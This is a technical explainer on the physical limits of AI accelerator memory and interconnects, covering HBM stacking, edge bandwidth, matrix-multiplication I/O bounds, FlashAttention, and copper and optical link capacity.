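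Kwon Seok-joon, a professor of chemical engineering interviewed in Korea JoongAng Daily's *China could gain ground as DRAM makers redesign memory cells*, estimates that 4F² memory could compete on cost in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. He expects the first 3D DRAM products in the early 2030s. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows what 3D DRAM will cost. If a chip with four times the bits costs four times as much to make, it saves space without lowering the cost per byte, which has stalled.

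### High-bandwidth memory

HBM stacks finished chips instead of individual cells. Up to 16 DRAM dies sit on top of a base die, which communicates with the processor. Copper wires called through-silicon vias run vertically through the dies, and tiny solder bumps connect each die to the next. The stack sits next to the processor on an interposer, a layer with far finer wiring than a circuit board. A stack of HBM4, the current generation, has more than 20,000 vias, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK Hynix konzentriert sich auf Fertigung und Kühlung von HBM*.

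These vias increase bandwidth but use up silicon. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, compare two SK hynix chips and find 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre in ordinary DRAM but only 0.16 in HBM. A layer of HBM therefore holds about half as much data as a layer of ordinary DRAM of the same area.

JEDEC, the industry's standards body, allows HBM4 dies of 24 or 32 gigabits. Twelve of the smaller dies make a stack of 36 GB, and eight such stacks would supply the 288 GB of a Rubin GPU. In late 2026 the options were as follows:

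| Stack | DRAM dies | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4, 12 layers | 24 gigabits | 36 GB | Mass production |
| HBM4, 16 layers | 24 gigabits | 48 GB | Customers testing it |
| HBM4E, 12 layers | 32 gigabits | 48 GB | Samples since mid-2026 |
| Largest HBM4 in the standard | 16 × 32 gigabits | 64 GB | Permitted |

Adding layers to a memory stack increases its capacity, but the stack may be no more than 775 micrometres tall. This is the thickness of the processor's wafer, and a taller stack would rise above the processor and obstruct the cold plate that cools them both, as an SK hynix engineer explains in Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding to HBM5* (2026). Sixteen DRAM dies and a base die have less than 46 micrometres each on average, including the gaps between them. Dies this thin warp and break easily. The height limit is somewhat flexible, since JEDEC has already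 raised it from 720 micrometres, and the industry is discussing 825 to 900 for 20-layer stacks.

Yield also limits how many layers a stack can have, and that limit is harder to relax. If each bonding step succeeds with probability p, a stack with n steps works with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, 89 percent of 12-layer stacks work, 85 percent of 16-layer stacks and 82 percent of 20-layer stacks. At 97 percent per step, only 54 percent of 20-layer stacks would work. *Scaling the Memory Wall* uses this calculation as a simplification and warns that real losses grow faster, because slight unevenness that is harmless in a few layers can ruin a taller stack.

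Stacked dies are also hard to cool, because much of the heat from the lower dies has to pass through the upper ones to reach the cold plate. DRAM leaks charge faster when it is hot. Thinner dies make cooling harder, because a larger share of the stack is then oxide, which conducts heat badly. According to SK hynix, the thermal burden has risen 2.2-fold over the generations of HBM it compared. *Scaling the Memory Wall* reports that HBM faults are already the most common cause of GPU failures in large data centres. SK hynix and Samsung plan to build heat-conducting paths into HBM5, which neither is likely to mass-produce before 2028.

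Manufacturers have long hoped that hybrid bonding would help with both height and heat. It joins the copper pads of neighbouring dies directly, without solder bumps, which removes the gaps between them. SK hynix calculates that in a 20-layer stack this would allow dies up to 24 percent thicker and reduce thermal resistance by about 35 percent. However, Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) reports that the surfaces may vary in height by no more than about 0.2 nanometres, less than the width of most atoms.

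Samsung announced in 2025 that it would use hybrid bonding for HBM4. SK hynix now rules out using it before HBM5, which Counterpoint Research expects around 2029 or 2030. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reports that cost and process-control problems could delay even the HBM5 date.

Li and colleagues expect the gains from stacking to end at about 20 dies. Tanj Bennett of the research firm SemiAnalysis doubts that stacking even that many is worthwhile. Extra layers share the same connection to the processor, so each bit gets less bandwidth. Bennett asked SK hynix why designers should not surround a shorter stack with cheaper memory. The company's engineer replied that training needs both capacity and bandwidth, but agreed that data for inference might be split between the two kinds of memory.

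### How much space a model needs

An HBM4 stack measures 12.8 by 11 by 0.775 millimetres, or 0.109 cubic centimetres. Its 36 GB are 2.9 × 10¹¹ bits, which gives a density of

2.9 × 10¹¹ / 0.109 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre.

Sandberg's upper limit of 5 × 10²¹ is about two billion times higher. Closing the gap would take 31 doublings, or 46 years at DRAM's fastest historical rate and three centuries at its recent rate.

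A model with ten trillion one-byte weights, over a hundred times as many as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, would need 10,000 GB of memory. This would take 278 stacks, with a combined volume of 30 cubic centimetres. The stacks for a thousand copies of the model would fit into a 30-litre rucksack. Data centres have ample room for this, and even a hundredfold increase in density would hardly change their size, because most of the building houses other equipment.

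*The Memory Wall* estimates that HBM costs at least three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5. If ordinary DRAM costs $3 per gigabyte, one copy of the weights would need at least $90,000 worth of HBM, and the rucksack would be worth at least $90 million. These figures leave out users' KV caches. The same article estimates that memory accounts for about half the cost of manufacturing an H100 and about 60 percent for its successor, Blackwell.

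Space for HBM is also limited because it has to sit right next to the processor. According to *Scaling the Memory Wall*, it fits along only two of the processor's four edges, since the other two carry connections to the outside. Li and colleagues consider a terabyte of memory in one package impractical, but in 2025 NVIDIA planned a GPU with 1,024 GB, the equivalent of sixteen stacks of the largest permitted size. The ten trillion weights would still have to be spread over about ten such GPUs, or 35 of the current Rubin model, and the GPUs would have to exchange partial results.

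Moving a bit of data over a longer distance also takes more energy. Dayo and colleagues give 5 femtojoules per bit for SRAM on the processor chip, about 2,000 for HBM and about 10,000 for memory on a circuit board. Reading the ten trillion weights once would take 0.4 joules from SRAM, 160 from HBM and 800 from the circuit board, assuming that much SRAM could fit on the chip. In decode, a model that uses all its weights reads them all again at every step.

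Dayo and colleagues conclude that designers should give each processor its own smaller memory, stacked directly on top, instead of trying to build one huge shared memory. Micron and Samsung are developing HBM that sits on the processor instead of beside it. Stacking them this way makes the wires as short as possible, but it puts heat-sensitive DRAM on top of the hottest chip in the machine.

### Dense storage that is slow to use

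A denser storage medium helps a running model only if the processor can also reach the data quickly. In *Future of Memory*, Liu, Radway and colleagues rate memory technologies on density and delay separately, and a technology that does well on one often does poorly on the other. Layered flash is among the densest types and has the longest delays, while SRAM has the lowest density and the shortest delays.

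DNA is a more extreme case. At Sandberg's 32 atoms per bit, and with atoms packed about as tightly as in the carbon design behind the ceiling, it would hold several hundred million times as much data per cubic centimetre as an HBM stack. But writing the data requires synthesising molecules and reading it requires sequencing them, and both take hours in a laboratory. Researchers have also stored bits in the positions of single atoms on a surface, which is slow too because a scanning microscope has to move and inspect the atoms one at a time. Either method might one day make a good archive, but neither could supply data fast enough for an accelerator that reads its weights many times per second.

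Resistive memory (RRAM), which stores a bit as a high or low electrical resistance, is a more realistic candidate. Li and colleagues estimate that RRAM with many layers could reach ten times the density of HBM4 and take less energy to read than DRAM. But it wears out, and writing to it takes a lot of energy. These drawbacks may not matter much for the weights of a finished model, which the accelerator reads constantly but rarely changes. The KV cache, which grows with every token, would still need DRAM or a similar memory.

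Li and colleagues therefore propose separate kinds of memory for long-lived and short-lived data. As with 3D DRAM, the obstacle is manufacturing. By 2022, SK hynix and Kioxia had built magnetic memory cells slightly denser than Micron's best DRAM, at 0.49 gigabits per square millimetre compared with 0.435. But two years later, according to *The Memory Wall*, the magnetic memories on sale still held megabytes rather than gigabytes.

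## How fast data can cross the edge of a chip

A memory's bandwidth is the number of connections between it and the processor multiplied by the rate at which each one carries bits. The MI455X, AMD's current accelerator, has 12 stacks of HBM4 with 2,048 data connections each, or 24,576 altogether. ServeTheHome puts the rate of each at about 7.6 gigabits per second. This gives

12 × 2,048 × 7.6 × 10⁹ / 8 ≈ 2.33 × 10¹³ bytes per second,

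which is the 23.3 TB per second that AMD advertises.

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has only eight stacks and reaches 19.2 TB per second by running each connection faster, at about 9.4 gigabits per second. JEDEC's HBM4 standard specifies 8. In July 2026 NVIDIA still described Rubin as reaching up to 22 TB per second, which would require 10.7 gigabits per second per connection. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that the company lowered the figure on its website in September without saying why. AMD instead increased the number of connections. The MI455X has three times as many as its predecessor, the MI355X, though each is slightly slower.

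HBM is fast mostly because it has so many wires. Dayo and colleagues give 358 gigabits per second for an ordinary DDR5 module, which works out to 5.6 gigabits per second on each of its 64 data wires. The wires of an HBM4 stack aren't much faster, but there are 32 times as many. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists 1,024 wires per stack for every generation from 2013 to 2023, while the data rate of each wire rose almost tenfold. HBM4 then doubled the number of wires. A stack's bandwidth has grown sixteenfold in 13 years, from 128 to 2,048 GB per second.

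### Area and edge

HBM sits beside the processor, so its wires have to leave the processor at the edge, while arithmetic circuits fill the area. If each HBM stack takes up 11 millimetres of edge, a square processor with 22-millimetre sides can fit four stacks along two edges set aside for memory. Doubling the sides to 44 millimetres makes room for four times as many arithmetic circuits but only eight stacks, so bandwidth only doubles. Each byte must then be used in twice as many operations to keep the circuits busy. In general, as *FengHuang* (2025) points out, a chip with X times the area has only √X times the perimeter.

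The edge is a strip several connections deep. The solder bumps that connect HBM are about 36 micrometres apart, so one row along 11 millimetres has room for 305 of them, and a stack's 2,048 data connections need at least seven rows. Power and control signals need additional bumps. The present ceiling is a limit of the technology, because finer bumps, more layers of wiring or faster signals would each carry more data across the same edge. But for any given kind of wiring, a larger chip has less bandwidth relative to its arithmetic.

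*Mozart* (2025) proposes cutting the processor into smaller pieces instead. Dividing one square into N smaller squares multiplies the total perimeter by √N without adding silicon. Four quarters of the 44-millimetre chip have 352 millimetres of edge in total, compared with 176 for the whole. The extra edge is available for memory only if the designer spreads the pieces out, because when they sit side by side all of it faces another piece. Even when spread out, the pieces need some of that edge to exchange data with each other. Rubin already consists of two processor dies, each about as large as a chipmaker can print in one piece, and they have to share results over a fast link.

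### The energy to move a bit

Longer wires take more energy because a chip sends each bit by changing the wire's voltage. Coarse connections also take more energy because fewer of them fit into the same space, so each must run faster and needs a drive circuit that uses more power. The energy figures from Dayo and colleagues for SRAM, HBM and circuit-board memory come from a comparison that also covers hybrid bonding. The last column applies their figures to a memory bandwidth of 20 TB per second, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits per second.

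| Connection | Example | Spacing | Energy per bit | Power at 20 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wires on the chip | SRAM | 0.028 µm | 5 fJ | 0.8 W |
| Hybrid bonding | Cache stacked on a processor | 9 µm | about 600 fJ | 96 W |
| Microbumps | HBM | 36 µm | about 2,000 fJ | 320 W |
| Solder bumps | DDR memory on a circuit board | 730 µm | about 10,000 fJ | 1,600 W |

The figure for SRAM holds only over short distances, since data from the far side of a large chip takes longer to arrive or takes more energy to move. The figure for HBM may be too low for a complete stack. Ma and Patterson's rough estimate for HBM4 is 40 watts at 1.64 TB per second, or about 3,000 femtojoules per bit, which would bring the total at 20 TB per second to 490 watts. Their estimate probably includes more of the stack's functions, such as refreshing its cells.

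These are large amounts of power for one accelerator. NVIDIA says that a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which leaves 2,500 watts for each, including its share of the CPUs, network and cooling. HBM at 320 watts uses about an eighth of that, and memory on a circuit board would use nearly two thirds. Ten times Rubin's bandwidth through microbumps would need more than 2,500 watts, so even if engineers could fit ten times as many wires along the edge, they would also have to reduce the energy needed to send each bit.

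### How little data a matrix multiplication can move

A chip needs less bandwidth if it does more with each number before discarding it, but there is a limit to how much reuse a given amount of fast memory allows. Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, found this limit by treating a calculation as a game with pebbles. Every number in the calculation is a point on a board, with arrows leading to it from the numbers that produce it. A blue pebble marks a number in slow memory and a red pebble marks one in fast memory. The player may compute a number only when all of its inputs have red pebbles, may never have more than M red pebbles on the board, and pays for every transfer between the two memories. For the ordinary multiplication of two n × n matrices, Hong and Kung proved that the player must make on the order of

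n³/√M

transfers, whatever the order of the moves.

Smith, Lowery and colleagues later found the exact leading term, 2n³/√M, in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* (2017). Their proof divides the calculation into segments in which the chip reads 2M numbers. Each segment can use at most 3M different numbers, including the M already in fast memory when it starts. Each multiply-accumulate uses one entry from each input matrix and one from the output, so it corresponds to a point in a cube, and the three entries are the point's shadows on three faces. The Loomis-Whitney inequality, a theorem in geometry, limits the number of points to the square root of the product of the numbers of distinct shadows on the three faces. There are at most 3M shadows in total, so the product is largest when each face has M, which allows at most M^(3/2) multiply-accumulates per segment. The full calculation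 has n³ multiply-accumulates, so it needs at least n³/M^(3/2) segments of 2M reads each, or 2n³/√M reads in total, minus a small correction for the last segment.

A simple program comes very close to this minimum. It keeps a square block of the output, about √M numbers on a side, in fast memory. At each step it reads √M numbers from a column of the first matrix and √M from a row of the second, multiplies every number in one group by every number in the other, and adds the products to the block. This is M multiply-accumulates for 2√M reads, or √M/2 per read. Halving the traffic requires a block twice as long on each side, which needs four times the fast memory.

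On current chips this is not a tight constraint. At 8-bit precision, the MI455X can do about 432 multiply-accumulates in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM. To keep up, the block must be 864 numbers on a side, which takes 3 MB if each running total occupies four bytes. The MI455X has a 192 MB cache, 64 times as much. Because of the square root, its arithmetic could be about eight times faster with the same HBM before large matrix multiplications had to wait for memory. (The same bound also applies between the cache and the smaller memories near the arithmetic units, where the margin is different.)

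Under this bound, a bigger chip of the same design can keep its arithmetic and edge bandwidth in balance for large matrix multiplications, even though its perimeter grows more slowly than its area. A chip with four times the area has four times the arithmetic but only twice the bandwidth at its edge, so it has to use each number it loads twice as many times. That takes four times the fast memory, which the larger chip has room for. Smaller transistors upset the balance, because they pack more arithmetic into each square millimetre while SRAM cells hardly shrink. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector gains nothing from holding a larger block in fast memory, because each weight is used only once.

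Hong and Kung saw that their result limits a special-purpose device with M words of memory to speeding up matrix multiplication by a factor of at most about √M, however fast its arithmetic is. Irony, Toledo and Tiskin extended the bound to groups of processors in 2004, according to Ballard, Demmel and colleagues in *Minimizing Communication in Numerical Linear Algebra*. In that version, M is the memory of one processor, and the bound covers the data that processors have to exchange. Faster methods, such as Strassen's, do fewer than n³ multiplications and need a different bound. Researchers derived one from the structure of Strassen's algorithm, according to *Spectral Lower Bounds on the I/O Complexity of Computation Graphs* (2019).

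### FlashAttention

The same reasoning applies to attention, the step in which a language model relates tokens to each other. For each token, the model computes a query, a vector of typically 128 numbers, and compares it with the key of every other token. With N tokens, this produces a table of N² scores. The softmax function then turns each row into weights that add up to one, which the model uses to average the tokens' values.

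A straightforward program writes the scores to HBM, reads them back for softmax, writes out the weights and reads those back for the averaging. At 128,000 tokens and 16 bits per number, the scores take up 33 GB and so do the weights, so the four transfers move 131 GB and take 6.8 milliseconds on a Rubin GPU. The arithmetic takes only 2.1 milliseconds at peak speed. These figures are for one attention head in one layer, and a large model has thousands of heads.

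FlashAttention is a program that never writes the table to HBM. It uses a general method that Xu and colleagues call tiling, which splits the calculation into blocks small enough for on-chip memory. The chip loads a block of queries into SRAM, then reads in the keys and values a few at a time. At each step it computes a small piece of the table, adds that piece's contribution to the output and discards the scores. The correct softmax weights depend on the whole row, so the program keeps a running total and the largest score so far for each row, and rescales its earlier contributions whenever these change.

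With 1,024 queries in the block, the queries and their unfinished outputs take up less than a megabyte. The chip reads all the keys and values 125 times, which comes to 8.2 GB, or a sixteenth of the earlier traffic. Moving that data takes 0.43 milliseconds, so arithmetic is now the limit. Doubling the fast memory allows twice as many queries per block and halves the traffic, whereas matrix multiplication needs four times as much fast memory to halve its traffic. Attention needs less because each query is short and the program can discard each score right after using it.

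Once FlashAttention has reduced memory traffic, the speed of other operations matters more. Softmax needs exponentials, which tensor cores do not compute, and NVIDIA gives this as a reason for Rubin's faster exponential units. FlashAttention helps much less in decode, because each head has only one new query per sequence and so there is no block of queries to share each read of the KV cache.

### Growth of arithmetic and bandwidth

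Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, or about 55 percent a year, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, or about 33 percent a year. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, 8-bit arithmetic speed grew by about 72 percent a year, memory bandwidth by 55 percent and NVLink bandwidth by 35 percent. NVLink's growth has been fairly steady since 2016. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*, it carried 160 GB per second per GPU that year and carries 3,000 now, an average increase of 34 percent a year.

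The trend looks different at 16-bit precision:

| Change of chip | 16-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Chip-to-chip bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 to B200 | about 7× | about 4× | 3× |
| NVIDIA B200 to Rubin | 1.6× | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| AMD MI355X to MI455X | up to 2× | 2.9× | 3.4× |

In the first row, which uses Patel and Singh's figures for arithmetic and memory, arithmetic grew faster. In the latest generation of both companies' chips, memory bandwidth grew faster, partly because HBM4 doubled the connections per stack, which won't happen every generation. Another reason is that the designers put most of their effort into lower-precision arithmetic. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's tensor cores only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers because it expects most training and inference to move to those formats. AMD's 8-bit arithmetic grew fourfold, faster than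 its memory bandwidth.

Ma and Patterson expect the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth to keep widening. The latest chips fit this expectation at low precision, but the 16-bit figures show that the widening is partly the designers' choice. A company that wanted a better-balanced chip could leave out some arithmetic units. Adding bandwidth is harder and has been getting more expensive. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the price of each GB per second of HBM bandwidth rose by 35 percent from 2023 to 2025, while for ordinary DDR4 memory it fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025.

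### Ways around the edge

*MemExplorer* (2026) notes that SRAM on the processor, or bonded on top of it, uses none of the chip's edge. Groq and Cerebras built accelerators around this. Groq's chip reads a few hundred megabytes of SRAM at about 80 TB per second, and Cerebras's wafer-sized chip has tens of gigabytes of SRAM and petabytes per second of bandwidth. Ma and Patterson say that language models soon outgrew SRAM alone, and that both companies later had to add external DRAM. But NVIDIA now offers racks of Groq chips to work alongside Rubin, so that each kind of chip can make up for what the other lacks.

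#### Memory stacked on logic

Putting DRAM directly on the processor would combine more capacity with connections across the whole face of the chip, so the number of connections would grow with area, as the amount of arithmetic does. An HBM4 stack covers about 141 square millimetres, enough for 1.7 million connections at the 9-micrometre spacing of hybrid bonding. Today, 2,048 connections carry data to a stack. Fewer than a tenth of the 1.7 million, each running at only one gigabit per second, could supply the bandwidth of an entire Rubin GPU.

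The energy needed to move each bit would keep bandwidth well below these numbers. At 600 femtojoules per bit, the 320 watts that carry 20 TB per second through microbumps would carry about 67 TB per second, a bit more than three times as much. This leaves out the energy that the DRAM uses internally to read its cells. Ma and Patterson suggest limiting the heat in such a stack by running the processor at a low clock speed and voltage. This would suit decode but make the chip worse at training and prefill.

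#### Custom base dies

A less drastic option is to put some of the computing into the base die of an HBM stack. The DRAM dies above it still deliver data at the same rate, so this doesn't increase the stack's bandwidth. Ma and Patterson estimate that it would cut power by a factor of two to three because the data travel a shorter distance. It would also reduce the amount of data crossing the processor's edge. To multiply a vector by an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of 8-bit weights, the base die would read all 67 MB of weights inside the stack, and only the vector and the result, some tens of kilobytes, would have to travel between the stack and the processor.

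HBM4E, the next version of HBM, lets customers adapt the base die, which can save power if memory makers can produce enough of the custom dies. Micron has arranged for the chipmaker TSMC to manufacture its version of the die. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* (August 2026) cites reports that HBM4E's complexity had strained supply and that NVIDIA was testing versions of its next accelerator with ordinary HBM4.

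#### Processing in or near memory

Some designs put small processors on the DRAM dies, next to the cells. Ma and Patterson call this processing in memory, and use "processing near memory" for designs that keep logic and memory on separate but nearby dies, such as computing in the base die. They estimate that processing in memory gives 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory and processing near memory gives 2 to 5 times, but they still prefer processing near memory for data centres.

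One reason is that manufacturers optimise a DRAM process for capacitors and low leakage, so its transistors are slower and use more power than those on a logic chip. Every processor also takes space away from the memory. *AME-PIM* (2026) notes that the processors in current commercial products support only a few operations. They have no built-in way to add up a group of numbers, which every matrix-vector product requires.

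Software is the other obstacle, because each processor on a DRAM die can work efficiently only with the memory bank beside it, which holds perhaps 32 to 64 MB. A 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights would have to be split into one or two thousand pieces that rarely exchange data. With processing near memory, each piece can be 16 to 32 GB, so three to five would be enough. Ma and Patterson are more hopeful about processing in memory for phones, which run smaller models for one user at a time and have far less power available.

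## How much one copper lane or optical fibre can carry

Accelerators send data to each other over lanes. A copper lane is a pair of wires that carries one stream of bits, and leading chips run each lane at 224 gigabits per second. For each symbol, the transmitter sets the voltage between the wires to one of four levels. Each level represents two bits, so the lane sends 112 billion symbols per second.

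A band B hertz wide has room for at most 2B independent symbols per second, so this lane needs at least 56 GHz. It then carries 4 bits per second for each hertz, and the Shannon-Hartley formula, C = B log₂(1 + S/N), gives the lowest signal-to-noise ratio at which that is possible:

S/N = 2⁴ − 1 = 15

or about 12 decibels. To carry 448 gigabits per second in the same band, the lane would need 8 bits per second per hertz and a ratio of 2⁸ − 1 = 255, about 24 decibels. Twice the data takes 17 times the signal power.

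The alternative is a wider band. With M voltage levels, the lowest possible ratio is M² − 1, which gives these options for 448 gigabits per second:

| Voltage levels | Bits per symbol | Band needed | Lowest possible S/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 112 GHz | 15 (11.8 dB) |
| 6 | 2.58 | 87 GHz | 35 (15.4 dB) |
| 8 | 3 | 75 GHz | 63 (18.0 dB) |
| 16 | 4 | 56 GHz | 255 (24.1 dB) |

Real receivers need a higher signal-to-noise ratio than this. At a ratio of 15, a receiver that picked the nearest of four levels would misread about 6 percent of the symbols. It needs a ratio of about 67, or 18 decibels, to reduce errors to one wrong bit in 10,000, which current error correction can handle. Better codes could therefore lower the required ratio by at most about 6 decibels. Adding levels raises the required ratio by about as much in practice as in theory. Liu, Tracy and colleagues (2025) calculate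 in *Next Generation CEI-448G Framework* that six levels need 3.6 decibels more than four, and sixteen levels need 12.1 decibels more than four.

In its framework for these links, OIF, an industry forum that writes their specifications, identifies the connector as the main obstacle to a wider frequency band. Current connectors work up to about 90 GHz, above which their pins start to resonate. This limit rules out using four signal levels at 448 gigabits per second and leaves very little margin for six. Cables that plug directly into the chip's package have already passed 106 GHz. Using laboratory instruments, engineers have sent 448 gigabits per second with six levels, with 2.4 wrong bits per million.

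OIF started work on the 448-gigabit specifications in February 2026. Klempa, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OIF CEI-448Gbps Fast and Furious Signaling Spec Development*, suggest using more signal levels while connectors remain the bottleneck and fewer once connectors improve. But signals with more levels tolerate less noise and need more complex processing at the receiver, according to *Advanced 400G-SerDes Modulations and Equalizers for GPU Cluster in AI Era* (2026), which simulates 440 gigabits per second over eleven measured circuit-board channels.

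### Loss in copper and the cost of correcting it

Copper carries high frequencies badly because alternating current concentrates near the surface of a conductor (the skin effect). At 1 GHz the current flows in a layer about 2 micrometres thick. The thickness falls with the square root of the frequency, so at 56 GHz it is less than 0.3 micrometres, and even slight roughness in the metal lengthens the current's path. The insulation around the wire also absorbs more energy at higher frequencies.

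Each metre of cable removes the same fraction of the power, so losses in decibels add up. If one metre lets through 1 percent of the power (a loss of 20 decibels), two metres let through 0.01 percent. OIF's target lengths for copper cable have shrunk accordingly, from three metres at 56 gigabits per second to two at 112 and one at 224. The 224-gigabit specification allows a loss of 40 decibels between the two chips at 56 GHz, so a component of the signal that starts at one volt at that frequency can arrive at as little as a hundredth of a volt.

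High frequencies weaken more than low ones, so sharp edges blur and each symbol spills into the ones after it. An equaliser reverses this by boosting the high frequencies and subtracting what remains of earlier symbols. Boosting a weak signal also boosts its noise, and slides from an OIF workshop (2025) describe a heavy penalty once the channel loses more than 20 decibels. Equalisation also takes power. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) puts the signal processing at about 0.5 picojoules per bit to reach the edge of a circuit board and 4 for a cable of up to a metre, out of about 5 for the whole link.

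The main drawback of error correction is delay. The usual code adds 30 check symbols to every 514 data symbols and can repair up to 15 wrong ones (a symbol here is a group of ten bits, not a voltage level). At 224 gigabits per second, an error rate of one bit in 10,000 produces 22 million wrong bits per second. The specification allows one in 10¹⁵ after correction, or about one every 75 minutes. But the receiver has to collect a whole block of 5,440 bits before it can repair anything, which takes 24 nanoseconds. For the stronger codes that faster lanes may need, Klempa and colleagues list delays of 50 to 200 nanoseconds, in which light travels about 10 to 40 metres through fibre.

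### The proportions of a cable bundle

Thicker cables lose less, and a machine can use many cables side by side. Miller and Ozaktas (1997), in *Limit to the Bit-Rate Capacity of Electrical Interconnects from the Aspect Ratio*, worked out how much this helps. For a cable of length L and cross-sectional area A, the skin effect makes the loss in decibels at frequency f proportional to L√f/√A. If the receiver can tolerate only a certain loss, the highest usable frequency is proportional to A/L², and so is the bit rate:

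maximum bit rate ≈ B₀ × A/L²

Splitting the area among many thin cables doesn't change the total capacity, because each cable carries proportionally less. Miller and Ozaktas find that B₀ is about 10¹⁵ bits per second for practical cables with two voltage levels and no equalisation, and about 10¹⁶ for fine wires on a chip. In these fine wires, the current fills the whole wire, and the signal's rise time is the wire's total resistance multiplied by its total capacitance. Both are proportional to length, so the rise time is again proportional to L².

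In their example, a bundle of cables 10 metres long connects two cabinets. Its total cross-section is 0.1 square metres, about 30 centimetres on a side, so A/L² is 0.001 and the bundle can carry about 1 terabit per second. By comparison, a single Rubin GPU exchanges up to 24 terabits per second over NVLink, counting both directions. Miniaturisation doesn't help, because halving every dimension of a machine leaves A/L² unchanged.

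Equalisation raises B₀ but does not change A/L². For a receiver that tolerates a loss of 20 decibels, Miller and Ozaktas put B₀ at about 10¹⁷ for practical cables, which would let the same bundle serve four Rubin GPUs. B₀ grows with the square of the tolerated loss in decibels, so tolerating 40 decibels would quadruple it. Svensson (2002) derives the same law with constants from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, depending on the kind of wire and how clean a signal the receiver requires. B₀ therefore depends on the choice of electronics and is a limit of the technology.

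NVIDIA's NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs. Kohli and Teissier count over 5,000 copper cables in it, each with a cross-section of 1.5 square millimetres. The cables total 3.2 kilometres, so the average length is about 0.64 metres. By the simple formula, a cable of that length could carry 3.7 gigabits per second, or 370 with equalisation. In the version with GB200 chips, each cable carries about 200 gigabits per second, just over half the equalised limit. If the cables were two metres long, that limit would fall to about 37.

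A designer can also put a repeater halfway along a cable, which halves L for each part and quadruples the limit. The repeater adds delay and uses power.

### Why a fibre stops responding to more power

Miller and Ozaktas compare copper with a glass fibre 15 kilometres long and an eighth of a millimetre thick. By their formula, a simple copper cable with the same dimensions could carry less than 0.1 bits per second. The glass absorbs about 0.2 decibels per kilometre, so the fibre loses only half of its light over that distance, and the loss hardly depends on how fast the light is switched.

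Fibre has a different limit. Light slightly changes the refractive index of the glass it passes through, by an amount that grows with its intensity, so strong signals distort themselves and their neighbours at other wavelengths. In the usual approximation, the power of this distortion grows as the cube of the signal power P. With N for the noise from amplifiers and k for a constant of the fibre, the signal-to-noise ratio is

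P / (N + kP³)

which is highest when the distortion kP³ equals half of N. If an operator doubles the power from there, the distortion rises to four times N and the ratio falls by 40 percent. The Shannon-Hartley formula for copper has no such turning point. This limit on fibre isn't absolute either, since the distortion follows from the signals themselves, and a receiver with enough computing power can calculate and remove some of it.

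Conventional long-distance systems use roughly 10 terahertz of spectrum. At 10 bits per second per hertz, counting both polarisations of the light, that comes to about 100 terabits per second. In 2024 a team led by Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) used 37.6 terahertz and sent 402 terabits per second through 50 kilometres of standard fibre, which is 10.7 bits per second per hertz. A signal-to-noise ratio ten times higher would have increased the data rate by only about 60 percent.

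Fibres with more paths for light have carried larger totals. NICT and its partners reported 22.9 petabits per second in 2023, over 13 kilometres of fibre with 38 cores, each carrying three separate patterns of light. In 2025 they sent 1.02 petabits per second over 1,808 kilometres through 19 cores, in a fibre no thicker than a standard one. That is 54 terabits per second per core, well below the 402 that a single core carried over the much shorter distance.

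Data centres use very little of a fibre's capacity. An optical lane there typically carries 200 gigabits per second, about a two-thousandth of the 402 terabits per second reached in the experiment. The fibre in that experiment could have carried the outgoing NVLink traffic of 33 Rubin GPUs. Data-centre lanes are limited by the cost and power consumption of the electronics and lasers at each end.

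### Links between accelerators

Accelerators communicate over two kinds of network. The scale-up network connects accelerators within a group, usually in one rack, and the slower scale-out network connects the groups. *Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025) gives 450 GB per second in each direction for NVLink in the H100's generation and 50 GB per second for Ethernet. NVLink reached 900 GB per second with the GB200 and 1,500 GB per second with Rubin. The fastest network adapters now carry 100 GB per second per port, and several accelerators may have to share one.

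The bandwidth an accelerator needs depends on the job. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with each layer split over eight accelerators. When the model processes 8,192 tokens at once, each accelerator sends 470 MB in every all-reduce. To finish in one to two milliseconds, it needs 235 to 470 GB per second. NVLink can supply this, but a 50 GB-per-second Ethernet link is too slow.

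Decode has a stricter latency limit. For one token, each accelerator sends only 57 KB per all-reduce, which Rubin's NVLink can send in 0.04 microseconds. But the model has 126 layers with two all-reduces each, and each all-reduce has to finish before the next calculation can start. Xu and colleagues calculate that if a token may take 10 to 25 milliseconds and communication may use a tenth of that, each all-reduce has 4 to 10 microseconds. The common ring method, in which each chip passes data to its neighbour, takes 14 rounds for eight chips. That leaves 290 to 710 nanoseconds per round, so an error-correcting code that adds 200 nanoseconds would take up much of that time.

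Distance adds little delay inside a rack. A signal takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel one metre, so it takes about 10 nanoseconds through a two-metre cable and 150 through a 30-metre fibre to another row. Switches also add delay, because each one has to read a message's address, choose an output and perhaps hold the message in a queue. A message passes through one switch in a network with a single layer of them, but can pass through three in a larger network with two layers. Starting the exchange and synchronising the chips also take time, whatever the cable length.

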